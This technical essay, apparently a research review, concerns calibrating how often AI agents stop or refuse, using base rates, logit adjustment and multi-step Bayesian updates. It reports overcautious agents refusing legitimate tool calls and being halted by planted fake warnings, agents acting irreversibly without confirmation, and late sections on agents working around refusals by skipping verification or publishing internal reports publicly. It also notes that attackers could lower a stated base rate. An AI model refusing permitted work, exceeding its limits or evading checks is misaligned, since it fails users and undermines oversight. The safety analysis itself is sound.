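The fewer weights a developer trains, the less the model can forget. Training only the output bias can't change the order of the scores. Training the last layer can change how the model weighs the evidence it already extracts, while training every layer can also damage its ability to extract that evidence. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models trained to refuse a simple copying task implemented the refusal mainly in their last two layers. This suggests starting with the last layers of a language model, though refusing to copy a symbol is very different from judging whether a user has agreed to a migration.

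Keeping the final stage short seems wise. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, froze the perception layers of the self-driving system SparseDrive and trained the rest for five passes through a mix of ordinary and dangerous scenes. Its driving in simulation was best after the second pass and then got worse. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a similar decline in another driving model, whose success rate fell from 55.09% to 45.12% when reinforcement learning continued beyond two passes. The paper attributes this to the model forgetting how to understand scenes.

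A classifier's base rate has reached its target when its average danger score on held-out natural actions equals the observed share of hazards. For an agent without a score, the developer can track how often it stops safe actions. To detect forgetting, the developer should track sensitivity (d′) on a large held-out set of hazards and go back to an earlier version of the model if d′ falls. The miss rate is a poor sign of forgetting because it should rise a little even without it. Once the base rate is right, hazards with weak evidence against them, such as a recursive delete with nothing else suspicious, no longer justify a stop.

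Two other methods help to keep hazard recognition. *ARC* (2021), a driving study, trained a policy against a simulated opponent that tried to make it crash. Without a safeguard, the policy became so cautious that it stayed an average of 21 seconds behind the car in front. A distillation loss, which penalises differences from the original policy, helped to prevent this. An agent developer instead needs to penalise differences from the hazard-trained model on stored hazards. If the model outputs a score, the penalty should allow for the intended shift of −5.52.

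The other method is to keep hazards above their natural frequency in the final stage. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making about 5% of the fine-tuning examples refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. A share of 5% is still 50 times the example's base rate. If the model outputs a score, the developer can use the formula to correct for the remaining excess by adding −3.96 to the log-odds. If it doesn't, the developer has to choose between some leftover caution and a greater risk of forgetting.

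### How a training mix changed a tool-calling agent

Kovalenko and Redchych found a strong version of this effect by accident, which they reported in October 2026 in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on 5,976 examples from a simulated office assistant and 15,001 from public collections of tool use. About 780 of the public examples contained stock phrases like "I don't have access to tools that...". About 16% of all the examples opened without a tool call.

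The fine-tuned model completed 99.4% of office tasks like those in its training. An outside benchmark includes 400 simple requests, each supplied with one function that the model should call. The original model called the function every time, but the fine-tuned model answered 374 of the requests without calling it. In 255 of those answers, it wrote that it did not have the function.

Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 public examples with refusal templates and limited the share of the remaining public examples that began without a tool call. Later they tried replacing 1,500 public examples with "near misses", in which the available tool is on the right topic but can't do the task, so the model should decline.

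| Model | Correct tool calls | Declines when no tool fits | Unconfirmed irreversible actions in 547 shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 |
| Original mix | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 |
| Cleaned mix | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 |
| Cleaned mix with near misses | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 |

Cleaning the mix restored nearly all of the correct calls, but it also made the model worse at declining when it should, because the filter removed examples that taught correct declines along with those that suppressed correct calls. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the cleaned mix cut the share of correct declines from 81.2% to 35.4%.

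In the last column, the model trained on the original mix paid, cancelled or refunded without asking five times as often as the model it started from, even though it refused far too often on the benchmark. Training on the near misses fixed the excessive refusals but made the model act without asking even more often. Declining requests and asking for confirmation before dangerous actions seem to be separate behaviours, so a single adjustment may not correct both, and a developer has to check each.

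Frequency alone doesn't explain the refusals either, since a model that had only learned the 16% share wouldn't have skipped the tool on 94% of simple prompts. Kovalenko and Redchych think the model had learned to refuse anything that looked like a request for a computation. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly traces over-refusal in chat models to cues that harmless requests share with harmful training examples. Natural-frequency data can correct this only if they include harmless requests with those cues.

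In a further experiment, Kovalenko and Redchych continued training the cleaned-mix model for just 300 steps, with half the batches teaching it to avoid templated refusals where it should have called a tool. It then declined only 36.2% of the requests that no tool fitted, compared with 77.5% for a model that had 300 more steps of ordinary training. Unconfirmed irreversible actions didn't rise (16, against 24). So a few hundred steps of late training can change an agent's readiness to act, and can easily make it act on requests it should decline.

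It is hard to predict how much a final training stage will change a model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compares ways of training models to refuse questions that a picture can't answer. In one test condition, training models to imitate example answers produced refusal rates of at least 83.9% in all three models. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, produced a refusal rate of 31.1% in one model and 88.7% in another.

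### The nearest tests with hazards

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on hazard-enriched data, given it a final stage at natural frequency, and measured both its needless stops and its misses. Zheng and colleagues came close in one respect by raising the share of safe cases late in their guard model's training, but 30% of its data were still hazards. The other near matches are in driving, where developers also add dangerous scenes to ordinary ones.

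Training on ordinary and dangerous scenes together doesn't always protect ordinary driving. Theocharous and colleagues trained on a mix of 100 ordinary scenes and 100 dangerous ones. The collision rate of one system, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2% on an independent set of dangerous situations. But on ordinary recorded traffic, the average error in its planned path three seconds ahead rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. A second system, UniAD, performed as well as before on ordinary traffic, but its collision rate on the dangerous set fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. They didn't then train on ordinary traffic alone, which might have repaired SparseDrive's planning.

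*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) shows that caution can also come from the answers in the training data. Generated dangerous scenes made up one ninth of each training set that included them, and the rest was ordinary driving. Changing the example answers for the dangerous scenes to keep a 1.5-second gap from the car in front reduced failures in dangerous tests from 34.0% to 26.7%. But in harmless versions of the same scenes, the car's loss of progress grew from about 1% to nearly 4% of the distance a human driver had covered. Hazards were equally common before and after the change, so correcting their frequency wouldn't remove this kind of caution. An agent could pick up the same habit from training examples that show it asking permission long before anything looks dangerous.

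The closest example of a calm final stage is in *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They selected the best of many training sequences and condensed them into a schedule of 300,000 steps, which includes 75,000 steps of fast, dense traffic early on and ends with 25,000 steps of smooth, well-spaced traffic. Over five runs, cars trained this way completed 85.4% of the test drives based on one set of recordings, compared with 79.6% for training on recorded traffic throughout and 81.6% for a method that concentrates on dangerous scenes. Ye and colleagues didn't test the six-stage schedule without its last stage, so the calm ending's contribution is unknown. The last stage is also calmer than real traffic, so it tests easy practice more than natural frequency.

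## Telling the model how common danger is

Logit adjustment requires access to a model's scores, and a final training stage requires access to its weights. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model may have neither, but it can write the base rate into the prompt: "About 1 in 1,000 consequential actions in this deployment is a hazard." If the model used this sentence correctly, the effect would be the same as logit adjustment, and the company could update the rate by editing one number.

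An ideal model that treats the stated base rate as correct would use it in place of the learned one and interpret the evidence as before. For the example agent, this would again shift the log-odds of every action by −5.52. A real model may shift them too little or too much on average, or shift some cases more than others. Uneven shifts can change the order of the scores, and so affect sensitivity as well as the criterion.

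### How far models move

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how models use stated base rates in a different judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were students' chat messages, local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, along with AI-written counterparts. Six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged them, each before and after post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

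The models were told in one prompt that AI had generated about 20% of the texts in the study, and in another that it had generated 80%. This raises the prior odds that a text is AI-generated from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal reader's log-odds should therefore rise by ln 16, or 2.77 nats (units on the natural-log scale), for every text. Laubrock calculated the actual shift from the probabilities that each model gave to the answers "human" and "AI". The table shows the actual shift as a share of the ideal shift.

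| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, human share named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 6% | 384% | 203% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 15% | 226% | not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18% | 394% | not tested |
| OLMo 2 7B | 36% | 194% | 158% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 42% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 132% | not tested |

All six models moved too little before post-training, and five moved too far after it. Gemma 3 12B's final shift of 10.93 nats multiplied the odds by about 56,000 instead of 16. The main prompt gave the AI share first ("about 20% by an AI and about 80% by humans"). Giving the human share first cut Gemma 3 4B's shift from 10.65 nats to 5.61, even though it conveys the same information.

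The shifts also varied more between texts after post-training. Before it, each model's shift was the same for nearly all texts. In one post-trained condition, the standard deviation of the shift reached 3.14 nats, enough to change the odds by a factor of 23.

Some of the overreaction occurs because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. The stated rate moved each model's log-odds by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations before post-training and by 2.0 to 5.3 afterwards, where the standard deviation is that of the model's log-odds among texts of the same class. The shift still increased in five of the six models, but by much less than it appears in the table. A developer with access to the scores could remove this part of the error with temperature scaling.

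A shift in the log-odds doesn't always change the answer. In 24 of Laubrock's 72 comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both stated rates. An agent that stops at almost everything might likewise shift its log-odds when told a base rate and still stop at almost everything.

These experiments differ greatly from an agent judging danger. The models were small, answered in one word without reasoning, and often judged authorship no better than chance. The stated rates were all between 20% and 80%, while the example agent needs a shift twice as large, down to a rate of 0.1%. Laubrock treats 2.77 nats as a reference point rather than a standard for every sensible reader, since someone who expects conditions to change may reasonably give a stated rate less weight. The percentages in the table may therefore be quite wrong for a larger agent, but a developer still has no good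 reason to assume that the agent will shift by the right amount.

### Too small a shift, or too large

Suppose the example agent gives an action a raw score of 90%, and the developer states a base rate of 0.1%. Also suppose the agent stops whenever its own estimate passes the example's threshold of about 1%. The middle column below shows the score after shifts of different sizes, and the last column shows how likely a hazard really has to be before the agent stops.

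| Actual shift, compared with −5.52 | Score that was 90% | Real probability at which the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.004% |
| Half | 36% | 0.06% |
| Full | 3.5% | 1% |
| 1.3 times | 0.7% | 5% |
| Double | 0.014% | 71% |
| 3.9 times | under 0.000001% | 99.999% |

Overcorrecting is more serious than undercorrecting. Applying half the correct shift leaves the odds of danger 16 times too high, so the agent acts as if a missed hazard were about 1,600 times as bad as a needless stop, instead of 100 times. It still stops too often, though less than before the correction. Applying double the correct shift makes the odds 250 times too low, so the agent acts as if a missed hazard were only 0.4 times as bad as a needless stop. It would go ahead with an action that had a 70% chance of causing serious harm.

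A developer who is unsure how strongly a model reacts should therefore start with wording that shifts its behavior too little. Recklessness is also harder to notice than remaining overcaution, because users see every needless stop but may not notice a missed hazard until it causes damage.

### Evidence that isn't a number

Language models do much better when the problem gives them all the numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gave models a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and the accuracy of a test, such as a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. With that test, a positive result means a probability of 8.3% at the 1% base rate and 79.4% at the 30% base rate. When asked for a single answer, all six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the small Qwen3 8B, shifted their log-odds by close to the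 ideal amount.

The same kind of problem was harder when written as a story. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, Qwen3 8B's estimates were off by an average of 30 percentage points, and the older GPT-4o mini's by 11. Asking GPT-4o mini to write the starting rate, the effect of the evidence and the final estimate on separate lines cut its error to 6 points.

An agent's situation is more like Laubrock's test than Jhang's. The agent has to judge from the text, without being told, how much more common a vague request to clean up old branches is before a hazard than before a safe action. It then has to combine that judgment with the stated rate. A model can therefore pass a test of Bayes' rule and still misuse a base rate in its work.

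It might help to ask the agent only how strongly the details point to danger, and have ordinary software combine its answer with the base rate. If the agent reports that the details are 20 times as likely when there is a hazard as when there isn't, and the base rate is 0.1%, the software would return a probability of about 2%. This would prevent arithmetic mistakes, but the agent's estimate of 20 might reflect an inflated prior, so the developer would have to check such estimates against labelled cases.

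The order of the questions may also matter. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told two older models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had performed surgery. The models' estimates of who was the doctor came close to Bayes' rule. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet first had to say how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, it put the probability at 100% in all 210 trials. When it gave its starting estimate first, the median was 95%. An agent's corrected score depends on log-odds, and this five-point difference is large in log-odds.

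### What instructions leave unchanged

A stated rate also competes with what the model learned in training. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) studied a similar conflict in nine language models that labelled online comments as toxic, hateful or offensive. The models first worked from the category name alone. They then received the data set's official definition, labelled examples, or both, and in some versions software chose the examples.

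The extra information corrected only 34.8% of the original errors, and 20.8% of those where a model had reported more than 90% confidence in its wrong answer. A sequence of three prompts that added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider corrected only 18.7% of errors overall and 8.5% of the high-confidence ones.

Yet the prompts easily changed how often the models flagged comments. Casanova and colleagues also tried definitions from other data sets. Definitions that covered only attacks on particular groups made the models' flagging rates 7 to 12 percentage points too low, while the broadest definitions made them 9 to 13 points too high. Wording seems to shift the threshold for flagging (the criterion, in signal-detection terms) more readily than it corrects a misreading of the evidence.

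This is partly encouraging, because a stated base rate only needs to move the criterion. But an overcautious agent's needless stops may be hardest to correct when it is most certain of danger. If it misreads a safe command and gives it a raw danger score of 99.99%, even the full log-odds shift of −5.52 leaves the score at 98%.

Models that are easy to steer can also be led into new errors. Under one borrowed definition, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 73.7% of its earlier errors, more than any other model, but it also got 21.0% of its previously correct answers wrong. Bad definitions didn't show up in the models' confidence, which averaged 87.0% with no definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the various definitions, right or wrong. A developer therefore can't use an agent's stated confidence to check whether it has understood a base rate. The study didn't test base rates or agents, and most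 of its models are now old, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

### Descriptions, examples and session history

Developers can also convey the rate without a number. A description such as "this is a staging environment, and every database in it is restored nightly" gives the model a reason to be less cautious, which may help it with actions the developer didn't foresee. But it's hard to predict how much less cautious the model will become, and the description mixes frequency with harm, since nightly restores make a bad migration less damaging but no less common.

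In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) show that a general instruction can help one model much more than another. They gave seven models 400 harmful requests in simulated workplaces such as banks and hospitals, then repeated the test with a system prompt that told the agent to put user safety first and refuse harmful requests. With this prompt, Llama-3.3-70B handled 60.6% of the requests safely, up from 23.6%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 5.7% to 14.8%.

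Showing the model examples at their natural frequency is impractical when hazards are rare. Twenty safe examples are compatible with any base rate up to about 14%, and it would take about 3,000 to make a rate above 0.1% unlikely. If a developer includes one hazard among the twenty to show the model what one looks like, the examples suggest a rate of 5%.

Examples are more useful for teaching a model what the evidence means. Laubrock gave the models up to 16 labelled texts, half written by humans and half by AI. With all 16, sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, while two examples hardly helped. An agent developer could show equal numbers of hazards and safe actions, and say in the prompt that the real mix is very different. The order of the examples also matters, because a model's answers can depend on the label of the last one, so Laubrock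 varied that label.

Earlier tasks in a session also serve as examples. Sun and colleagues found that agents became more careful after completing ordinary tasks, although an ideal reader would, if anything, take those tasks as evidence that hazards were slightly rarer. Llama-3.1-8B handled 57.8% of harmful requests safely when they came after 20 ordinary tasks, compared with 5.7% when they came at the start of the session. All seven models improved, and the best of them rose from 82.9% to 91.8%.

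Average scores on two tests of ordinary tool use hardly changed, so the history seems to have made the agents better at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary work gradually puts the model into its role as an agent. A run of safe tasks didn't have the same effect as a statement that danger is rare, so a developer shouldn't count on an overcautious agent becoming less cautious during a session.

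Sun and colleagues found that a history of refusals made agents more cautious in ordinary tasks. They started the session with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, before giving the agent those tasks.

| Model | Ordinary tasks refused, no history | After 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5.9% |
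| Gemma-4 4B | 15.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 0.8% |

Some of this increase may be reasonable, since an ideal reader who had seen 20 harmful requests in a row would also expect more of them. But in an overcautious agent, the refusals in the history would mostly be needless. If needless refusals have the same effect, each needless stop makes the next more likely. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer easily could by comparing stop rates before and after a false alarm in the same session.

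Starting a new session would clear the refusals, but it would also return the agent to the point where it is worst at recognising harmful requests. Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent complete 5 to 10 ordinary tasks before its real work. The agent has to do these tasks itself. When the researchers replaced Llama-3.1-8B's replies in the history with agreeable phrases like "Sure, I can help", its score on one tool-use test fell from 79% to 50%, because it learned to answer in words instead of calling tools.

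### Putting a rate in the prompt

A number is the easiest of these options to check and update, but it needs to specify what is being counted. "Hazards occur 0.1% of the time" could refer to actions or to tasks. If a task includes 50 consequential actions, a rate of 1 in 1,000 actions can mean a hazard in about 1 task in 20. The statement should also make clear that the rate applies before the agent has looked at the details. Otherwise the model may treat 0.1% as the probability of harm for every action, including a forced overwrite of a shared branch. A fuller version is: "Before you consider the details, about 1 in 1,000 consequential actions here would cause serious harm. Strong signs of danger in a particular action still justify stopping."

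The developer then has to adjust the wording to suit the agent's measured behavior. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) recommends testing several plausible definitions before labelling at scale, and the same advice applies to statements of the base rate. The developer can run the agent on the same labelled actions without a stated rate and with several versions of the statement. If the agent gives scores, a plot of the log-odds with the statement against those without it shows the average shift and how much it varies across actions. If the agent only acts, the developer can count needless stops and missed dangers, weight them by the real base rate and how serious each kind of error is, and keep the version with the lowest total.

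A run without a stated rate is essential to the comparison. Laubrock's main result compares two stated rates, so it doesn't show how completely a stated rate replaces the one a model learned in training. The sentence stating the rate may also have an effect of its own. Adding one that gave the AI share as 50% moved the criterion by an average of 0.42 standard deviations compared with no sentence.

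A developer could also compensate by changing the stated rate. If the example agent consistently shifts twice as far as it should, stating a rate of 1.6% would produce the shift meant for 0.1%. But the agent might repeat the false figure to a user or use it in a calculation, so it seems better to keep the figure true and change the wording around it. Either way, the developer should repeat the test after every model update, since post-training alone took Gemma 3 4B from 6% of the ideal shift to 384%.

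Developers who can see the scores must also avoid correcting the same error twice, as they must after a final training stage. If the statement moves the log-odds by the full −5.52, the developer should add nothing to the logits, and if it moves them by only −2, the developer should add the remaining −3.52. Using a raw-score threshold such as 0.71 can also correct the error twice, because the developer calculated it for scores produced without the statement.

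Finally, the figure should come only from a trusted operator, meaning the company or person responsible for the deployment, through a system prompt that users and documents can't change. If an attacker persuaded an ideal reader that hazards occur once in a million actions, a raw score of 99.9% would fall to 0.4%, low enough for the example agent to go ahead. Text that an agent reads during a task can also make it needlessly cautious. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026), fake compliance warnings in documents kept Gemini 3 Flash from finishing 9.8% of 51 legitimate tasks, and 86.3% when its prompt told it to put caution first.

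## Carrying a corrected estimate through many steps

A correction that works for one decision can fail over a whole task, because the agent makes many decisions and the evidence for one is often relevant to the next. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of real coding-agent use, recorded an average of more than 9 requests per session and about 11 tool calls per request, or roughly 100 actions per session. The mathematics is simplest for agents with a separate danger estimate, such as a guard model's score, that software checks before each action. The calculation then depends on whether the hazard stays the same throughout the task or arises anew with each action.

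### A hazard that lasts the whole task

Suppose an agent is meant to work on a test copy of a database, but in 1 of every 1,000 tasks it has a connection to the live one. The connection doesn't change during the task. The agent only learns more about it along the way, from a hostname, say, or a table of orders that customers placed that morning. Bayes' rule applies at each step, and the odds after one step become the prior odds for the next. Over n steps, this gives

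odds after n steps = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio n

The prior enters the calculation once, at the start. The table assumes that each clue is three times as likely with a live database as with a test copy, and that the agent learned a base rate of 20% for live databases.

| Clues so far | Probability of a live database, real prior (0.1% of tasks) | Same, learned prior (20% of tasks) |
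|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 43% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 69% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 69% | 99.8% |

With the real prior, the estimate passes the example's threshold of about 1% at the third clue and passes 50% at the seventh. With the learned prior, it is above 1% before the agent sees any clues and passes 50% at the second. The inflated prior raises the estimate about as much as five clues would, since five clues multiply the odds by 243 and training multiplied them by about 250.

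Reassuring clues work the same way in reverse. If each is three times as likely with a test copy, three of them lower the learned 20% to 0.9%, so a wrong prior should matter less in a long task. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) note that Bayesian methods recover from nearly any prior if they run long enough, but that short tasks leave little time for this. For one family of methods, they prove that the reward lost to a wrong prior is at most proportional to its distance from the true prior times the square of the number of steps.

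An agent that stops at a fixed threshold falls outside that family, because a tiny change in its estimate can flip its decision. A worse problem is that it gathers no more evidence once it stops. An overcautious agent's estimate can stay at 20% for this reason alone, so it seems sensible to let the agent run a few read-only checks before it stops.

### Why the correction enters only once

Robots that map their surroundings use the same recursion. They divide space into cells, and for each cell they keep the log-odds that something occupies it. Agha-mohammadi, Heiden and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-rich grid mapping*, give the standard update:

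new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds from this reading alone − prior log-odds

The last term subtracts the prior because the log-odds from each reading already include it, and every reading would otherwise add it again. A guard model that scores each step separately has the same problem. In the example, each of its scores contains the learned prior of −1.39. Software should subtract −1.39 from each score, add up the results, and add the real prior of −6.91 once. Starting the total at −1.39 and adding the constant of −5.52 once gives the same result.

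A developer who instead adds −5.52 to each of five step scores and then sums them shifts the total by −27.6, which makes the odds of danger about a trillion times too low. Five strong clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, should raise the probability of a live database from 0.1% to 99.97%, but this mistake would put the estimate at about 3 in a billion.

Summing the raw scores without removing the learned prior is also wrong, since it counts that prior, −1.39, at every step. A five-step test would miss the error because five times −1.39 is −6.93, which happens to be almost exactly the real prior. Over 20 steps, the repeated prior adds up to −27.7, and the agent would ignore almost any sign of danger.

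Other classifiers read the whole history at every step. Claude Code's, for instance, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so far. Each score from such a classifier already combines all the evidence with one copy of the learned prior, so the developer should add −5.52 to each score and use only the latest one. Summing five of these scores would count the first clue five times and the second four times. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) warns against a related mistake, treating a classifier's odds for the history plus a new step as the contribution of the new step alone. Subtracting the previous score from the current one gives the new step's contribution, and the prior cancels whether it was right or wrong.

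### Evidence that repeats itself

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one measures what the new evidence adds to everything before it. Suppose the same suspicious hostname turns up in a configuration file, then in a log, then in five error messages. Software that treats these as seven separate clues, each with a ratio of 3, will put the chance of a live database at 69%. If the later six only repeat the first, the correct figure is 0.3%.

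Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020) address this problem for video in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*. They build on the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald invented in the 1940s and which adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total reaches one of two limits. Their simplest version scores overlapping pairs of steps. For five steps, it adds the log-odds of the four pairs, then subtracts those of the three middle steps, which the pairs count twice, and subtracts the training prior once. The developer then adds the real prior. If all five steps show the same hostname, the total before adding the real prior is exactly the evidence from one clue. Pairs can't detect a hostname that reappears ten steps later. Longer windows can, but they are harder to train and may dilute a brief warning sign.

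Speech recognizers use a cruder remedy, dividing the summed log-likelihood by a constant. According to *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016), they do this because neighboring slices of sound are so correlated that a proper treatment would be very hard. With a divisor of 3, the seven hostname sightings would give an estimate of 1.3%, which is still too high but much closer. The divisor must apply only to the evidence, because dividing the prior log-odds of −6.91 by 3 as well would raise the base rate from 0.1% to 9%.

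The hazard can also change partway through a task, for example when the user switches the connection to the live database. After 20 reassuring clues with a ratio of 1/3, the agent's estimate would need 23 alarming ones to pass the 1% threshold. *OHM* (2022), a mapping system for robots, limits how much evidence can accumulate for either state so that it can detect a change. If the agent's estimate could never fall below 0.01%, five alarming clues would be enough.

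Looking a fact up is often better than estimating it. Anthropic hides tool outputs from Claude Code's classifier so that planted instructions can't reach it, but this also prevents the classifier from seeing a telltale hostname in an output. More recently, Anthropic began giving the classifier some facts directly, such as whether a push is going to a public repository and whether a destructive command would discard uncommitted work. A developer could also supply the database's address.

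### Rates per action and rates per task

Many hazards are new each time. A payment can go to the wrong account whether or not the previous one was correct. If 0.1% of consequential actions are hazards and they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a 50-action task is

1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%

For these hazards, the estimate starts again from 0.1% at each action. Clues about an earlier payment shouldn't carry over unless both payments could share a cause, such as a hijacked agent.

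Mixing up the two rates can make the estimated danger too high or too low. If a developer uses the task rate of 4.9% as the prior for each action, every action with neutral evidence lands above the 1% threshold, and the agent stops constantly. That prior would also imply a hazard in 92% of 50-action tasks. Using the action rate of 0.1% as the prior for a monitor that judges whole tasks underestimates the odds of danger by a factor of 51.

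The conversion assumes that hazards occur independently, but real hazards probably cluster. In 50-action tasks, a hazard rate of 0.1% per action could mean that 5% of tasks contain one hazard each, or that 1% contain five each. If the hazard comes from working on a live database, the same rate could mean that every action is hazardous in 0.1% of tasks and none is in the rest. Distinguishing between these patterns requires logs of whole tasks.

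Published figures are often given per step or per task, but not both. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If irreversible calls were independent, about a third of 50-call tasks would include at least one. But Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sessions, and long tasks made up more of the sample because they contain more calls. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) score whole tasks. They report a 7% over-refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark whose interactions average 14.7 turns. If refusals were independent across turns, that would be about 0.5% per turn.

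### How false alarms add up

Even when false alarms are rare per action, they can interrupt most long tasks. The table uses the false-alarm rates for Claude Code's full permission system (0.4%) and for its fast first pass alone (8.5%), and assumes false alarms are independent.

| Checked calls in a task | At least one false alarm, at 0.4% per call | At 8.5% per call |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 83% |
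| 50 | 18% | 99% |
| 200 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Actual sessions may go better than this. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial, justified or not. At 0.4% per call, that is the share expected if each session had only about 26 checked calls. Many calls skip the classifier, and false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of work, leaving other sessions with none.

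How much a false alarm matters depends on what the agent can do next. If each one ended the session, over half of the 200-call tasks would fail. Claude Code's agent can usually retry by another route, which is why Anthropic calls its false alarms "survivable". Three refusals in a row bring in a human. If false alarms were independent, they would cause this in only about 1 in 80,000 sessions of 200 calls. But a retry tends to resemble the action the classifier just refused. If each retry had a 50% chance of another false alarm, about 18% of those sessions would reach three refusals in a row.

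The right threshold for stopping also depends on how much work a stop wastes. Suppose that every stop ended the task and wasted work worth 50, while a missed hazard still caused a loss of 100. If the probability of a hazard is p, going ahead would lose 100p on average and stopping would lose 50, so the agent should stop only when p is above 50%. When the agent can retry with little loss, the threshold is about 1%. Saving the agent's work so that it can resume after a stop therefore improves safety as well as convenience, because it makes stopping worthwhile on weaker evidence.

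For a hazard that lasts the whole task, one interruption ought to be enough. If a person confirms that the database is a test copy, the software should treat that answer as strong evidence for the rest of the task, whereas a check with no memory would interrupt the person again at the next delete. But the software must not apply the answer too broadly. Some of the dangerous actions that Claude Code's classifier allowed came after the user had approved a similar action in the same session.

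A developer can also set the threshold for whole tasks to avoid modeling the dependence between steps. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a false alarm if the monitor goes off at any step of a safe sequence. In terms of danger scores, the developer takes the highest score from each of a set of safe tasks and picks a threshold that few of these scores exceed. With 99 safe tasks and a target false alarm rate of 5%, their formula allows four scores above the threshold. On math problems and harmful conversations, their method was competitive with monitors that model every step separately, and its correct alarms came earlier.

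The guarantee holds only for tasks similar to those in the calibration set, including in length. It also requires a very low false-alarm rate. If alarms were independent, interrupting only 5% of 200-call tasks would require a rate of about 0.026% per call, a sixteenth of Claude Code's. The developer should expect more misses at that lower rate.

### When the agent's behavior changes the base rate

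All these calculations need a real base rate, and the agent's own choices help to determine it. A developer will usually measure the rate while the overcautious version is in use. That version stops before much of the risky work, so its logs contain little of it. In this invented example, the corrected agent goes on to work on shared systems more often:

| | Routine actions | Hazards among them | Actions on shared systems | Hazards among them | Overall base rate |
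|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcautious agent | 95,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.10% |
| Corrected agent | 75,000 | 39 | 25,000 | 250 | 0.29% |

The overall rate of danger has nearly tripled, although neither kind of action has become more dangerous. The right constant is now −4.45 instead of −5.52, and a developer who keeps the old one underestimates the odds of danger by a factor of almost three while the agent is taking on riskier work. Separate base rates for routine actions and actions on shared systems would have remained correct.

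The rate could also fall if needless stops provoke workarounds, because an agent that meets fewer of these stops would then attempt fewer hazards. Several incidents in Anthropic's accounts began with an obstacle that led to this kind of workaround. After a deployment failed a check, an agent retried with a flag that skipped verification. Another agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site. Anthropic tells its agent not to work around a refusal, but nobody seems to have measured how often it does so anyway.

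Users also adapt. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. An agent that interrupts less may earn this trust sooner and receive more ambitious tasks. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that change the outcomes they predict. They call a model performatively stable if its predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them, and they work out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model.

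An error rate measured under one policy can understate the mistakes made under another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that copies an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Acting alone for T steps, the learner can make up to T²ε mistakes, because one mistake can lead to situations the expert never showed it. For 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 2.5 mistakes, compared with 0.05 if errors did not compound. This is the worst case, and an agent that can recover from its mistakes does much better. Their remedy is to let the learner act, have the expert label the situations it reaches, add these to the training data and repeat.

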